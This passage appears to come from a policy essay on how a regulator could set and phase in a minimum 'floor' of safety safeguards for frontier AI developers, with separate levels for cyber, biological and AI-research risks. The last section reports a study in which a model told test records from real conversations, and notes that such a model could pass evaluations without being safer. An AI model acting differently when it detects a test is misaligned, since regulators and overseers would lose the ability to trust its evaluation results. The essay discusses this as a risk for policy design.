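Developers can also easily manipulate a target share if the regulator keeps adjusting the floor to meet it. If all ten developers lowered their assessments by a fifth, the floor that binds three of them would fall from 55% to 44%. Because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, a single company could move the share by 20 percentage points or more.

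The share of developers bound by the floor works better as a check on a level chosen in another way. If a floor based on costs turned out to bind nine developers in ten, either the default would be too strict or nearly everyone would be underestimating the risk. The regulator should find out which before it enforces the floor.

### A low start and a timetable

The Basel Committee planned to start its floor at 50% and raise it to 72.5% over five years. An AI regulator could phase in a floor the same way while it collects evidence about p and h. In the example with p at 10% and h at 20, the average cost per model is €7.5 million a year without a floor. It falls to €6.2 million with a floor of 50%, to €5.4 million at 60% and to €5.2 million at 67.5%. Most of the reduction comes from the early steps because they remove the largest shortfalls.

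Starting with a low floor also costs little if the regulator has overestimated the problem. With p at 5%, a floor of 50% costs about €75,000 more per model per year than no floor.

AI models change much faster than banks' loan books. Developers may release several generations before a five-year timetable ends, and the most dangerous models could arrive while the floor is still low. Whoever writes the timetable has to guess how fast AI will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in a large forecasting tournament underestimated AI progress. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters did better for 2025, getting benchmarks about right but underestimating revenue growth.

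Timetables also slip, as Britain's and Canada's did for the output floor. An AI law could make each increase automatic unless the regulator publishes evidence that the floor is already too high. It could also bring an increase forward after a serious incident or a jump in what models can do.

The floor can phase in safeguards that developers can strengthen step by step, such as outside tests. It should require full protection against theft from the beginning, because a developer can't recover a model stolen in the first year.

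### Different levels for different risks

Both p and h vary by risk, so a single level would fit some risks badly. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive common minimum thresholds for three risks. Their thresholds are capability levels at which every developer would have to add safeguards, but a regulator could use the same tests to decide when a higher floor should apply.

**Cyberattacks** were the easiest risk to address. Anterola and colleagues propose testing models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, with a fixed limit on the model's computation. No model completed the whole attack until 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. A law could, for example, set the floor at 50% for models that never complete the attack and at 80% for those that complete it at least once. It would have to fix the number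 of attempts in advance, because two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 3% and 56%.

For **biological weapons**, Anterola and colleagues judge that there is too little evidence to support a number. That uncertainty doesn't justify a low floor, because a wide range of possible harm raises the average. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The estimate fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting round their models' safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. AI developers control only the first of these measures, so a floor on their safeguards would bring only part of the reduction.

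**AI that automates AI research** could lead to harm in more than one way. Anterola and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the trend in AI progress and checking whether a new model breaks it. A regulator could raise the floor when that happens. This signal may come late, because the company could already be using a model internally before anyone can measure its effect on the trend.

When a test triggers a higher floor, a small difference between two models can lead to a large difference in the safeguards required. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that most risks vary continuously, whereas thresholds divide models into separate groups. In the cyberattack example, a developer would owe 50% of the safeguards for a model that just fails to complete the attack and 80% for a nearly identical model that succeeds. Adding a level between them, for models that complete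 most of the steps, would reduce this difference and developers' incentive to keep a model just below the threshold.

### Whether severe risks should allow any relief

Touzet and colleagues argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that regulators should demand proof of safety for them instead of an estimate. They also explain that nobody can yet provide such proof for advanced AI. A floor of 100% would not provide it either, because it would guarantee that a developer used every default safeguard, but not that the safeguards worked.

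In the cost formula, the best floor approaches 90% as h grows but never exceeds it. No model in the example needs more than 90%, so a higher floor would add costs without preventing more harm. If some models needed the full default and the harm were large enough, the best floor would be 100% by the same reasoning.

A model may also be too dangerous to release even with every default safeguard. The regulator should then block the release, since no floor on those safeguards would be high enough. Jackson and colleagues compare this idea of intolerable risk with the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, which prohibit the weapons instead of managing the danger.

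For risks below that point, refusing any reduction in a developer's obligations makes sense where its tests reveal very little, as with loss of human control, or where the damage is irreversible and the safeguard is cheap. In other cases, refusing would remove the reward for making a model safer.

### Who should set and review the level

Setting the level requires a value judgement and a technical estimate, and different people should make them. The value judgement is how much burden to accept to avoid a given harm. This depends on risk tolerance, which Touzet and colleagues leave to policymakers. A technical body can then estimate how often assessments are wrong and how much protection each safeguard gives. If it publishes its values for p, c and h, a government that wants a lower floor has to say which of them it disputes.

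Developers would supply much of the evidence, so others need to check it. Some of the experts Jackson and colleagues consulted thought that developers should build the basic risk models and that outside evaluators should challenge those models with independent information. They also warned against letting an organisation provide services to a developer and later audit it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes an early example of outside criticism, in which OpenAI invited third parties to comment on drafts of its gpt-oss risk assessment. If reviewers recorded how often they changed a developer's conclusion, and in which direction, regulators could make a first estimate of p.

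No existing body could enforce a common level. Anterola and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for missing a shared minimum. They see the EU's Code of Practice or a successor to SB 53 as possible ways to enforce one.

Jackson and colleagues report broad agreement that new evidence should trigger updates to risk models, in addition to any scheduled updates. Such evidence could be a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, or a test result that contradicts an earlier assumption. The same events could trigger a review of the floor, with a yearly review in case nobody notices them.

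A review of the floor shouldn't always change it. *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026) tested thresholds for enforcing rules on assets such as cryptocurrencies. When a missed violation was treated as 25 times as bad as a false alarm, recalculating the threshold from only the latest data made the results worse. An AI regulator that reset the floor based on a few recent incidents could make the same mistake. To avoid this, it could limit each change to a few percentage points unless the evidence is strong.

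The best level for the floor rises as models become more capable and falls as tests improve. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) expects better measurement to reduce the need for large safety margins. In the cost example, if a new generation of models doubled h while better tests halved p, the best floor would be 66%, almost the same as before.

But a regulator should be slow to believe that p has fallen. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own behaviour came from tests or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. A model that can tell the difference could produce reassuring test results without being any safer. The regulator should therefore lower the floor only after developers' predictions have matched what their models did in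 real use, over several releases and for the kinds of harm that the floor covers.
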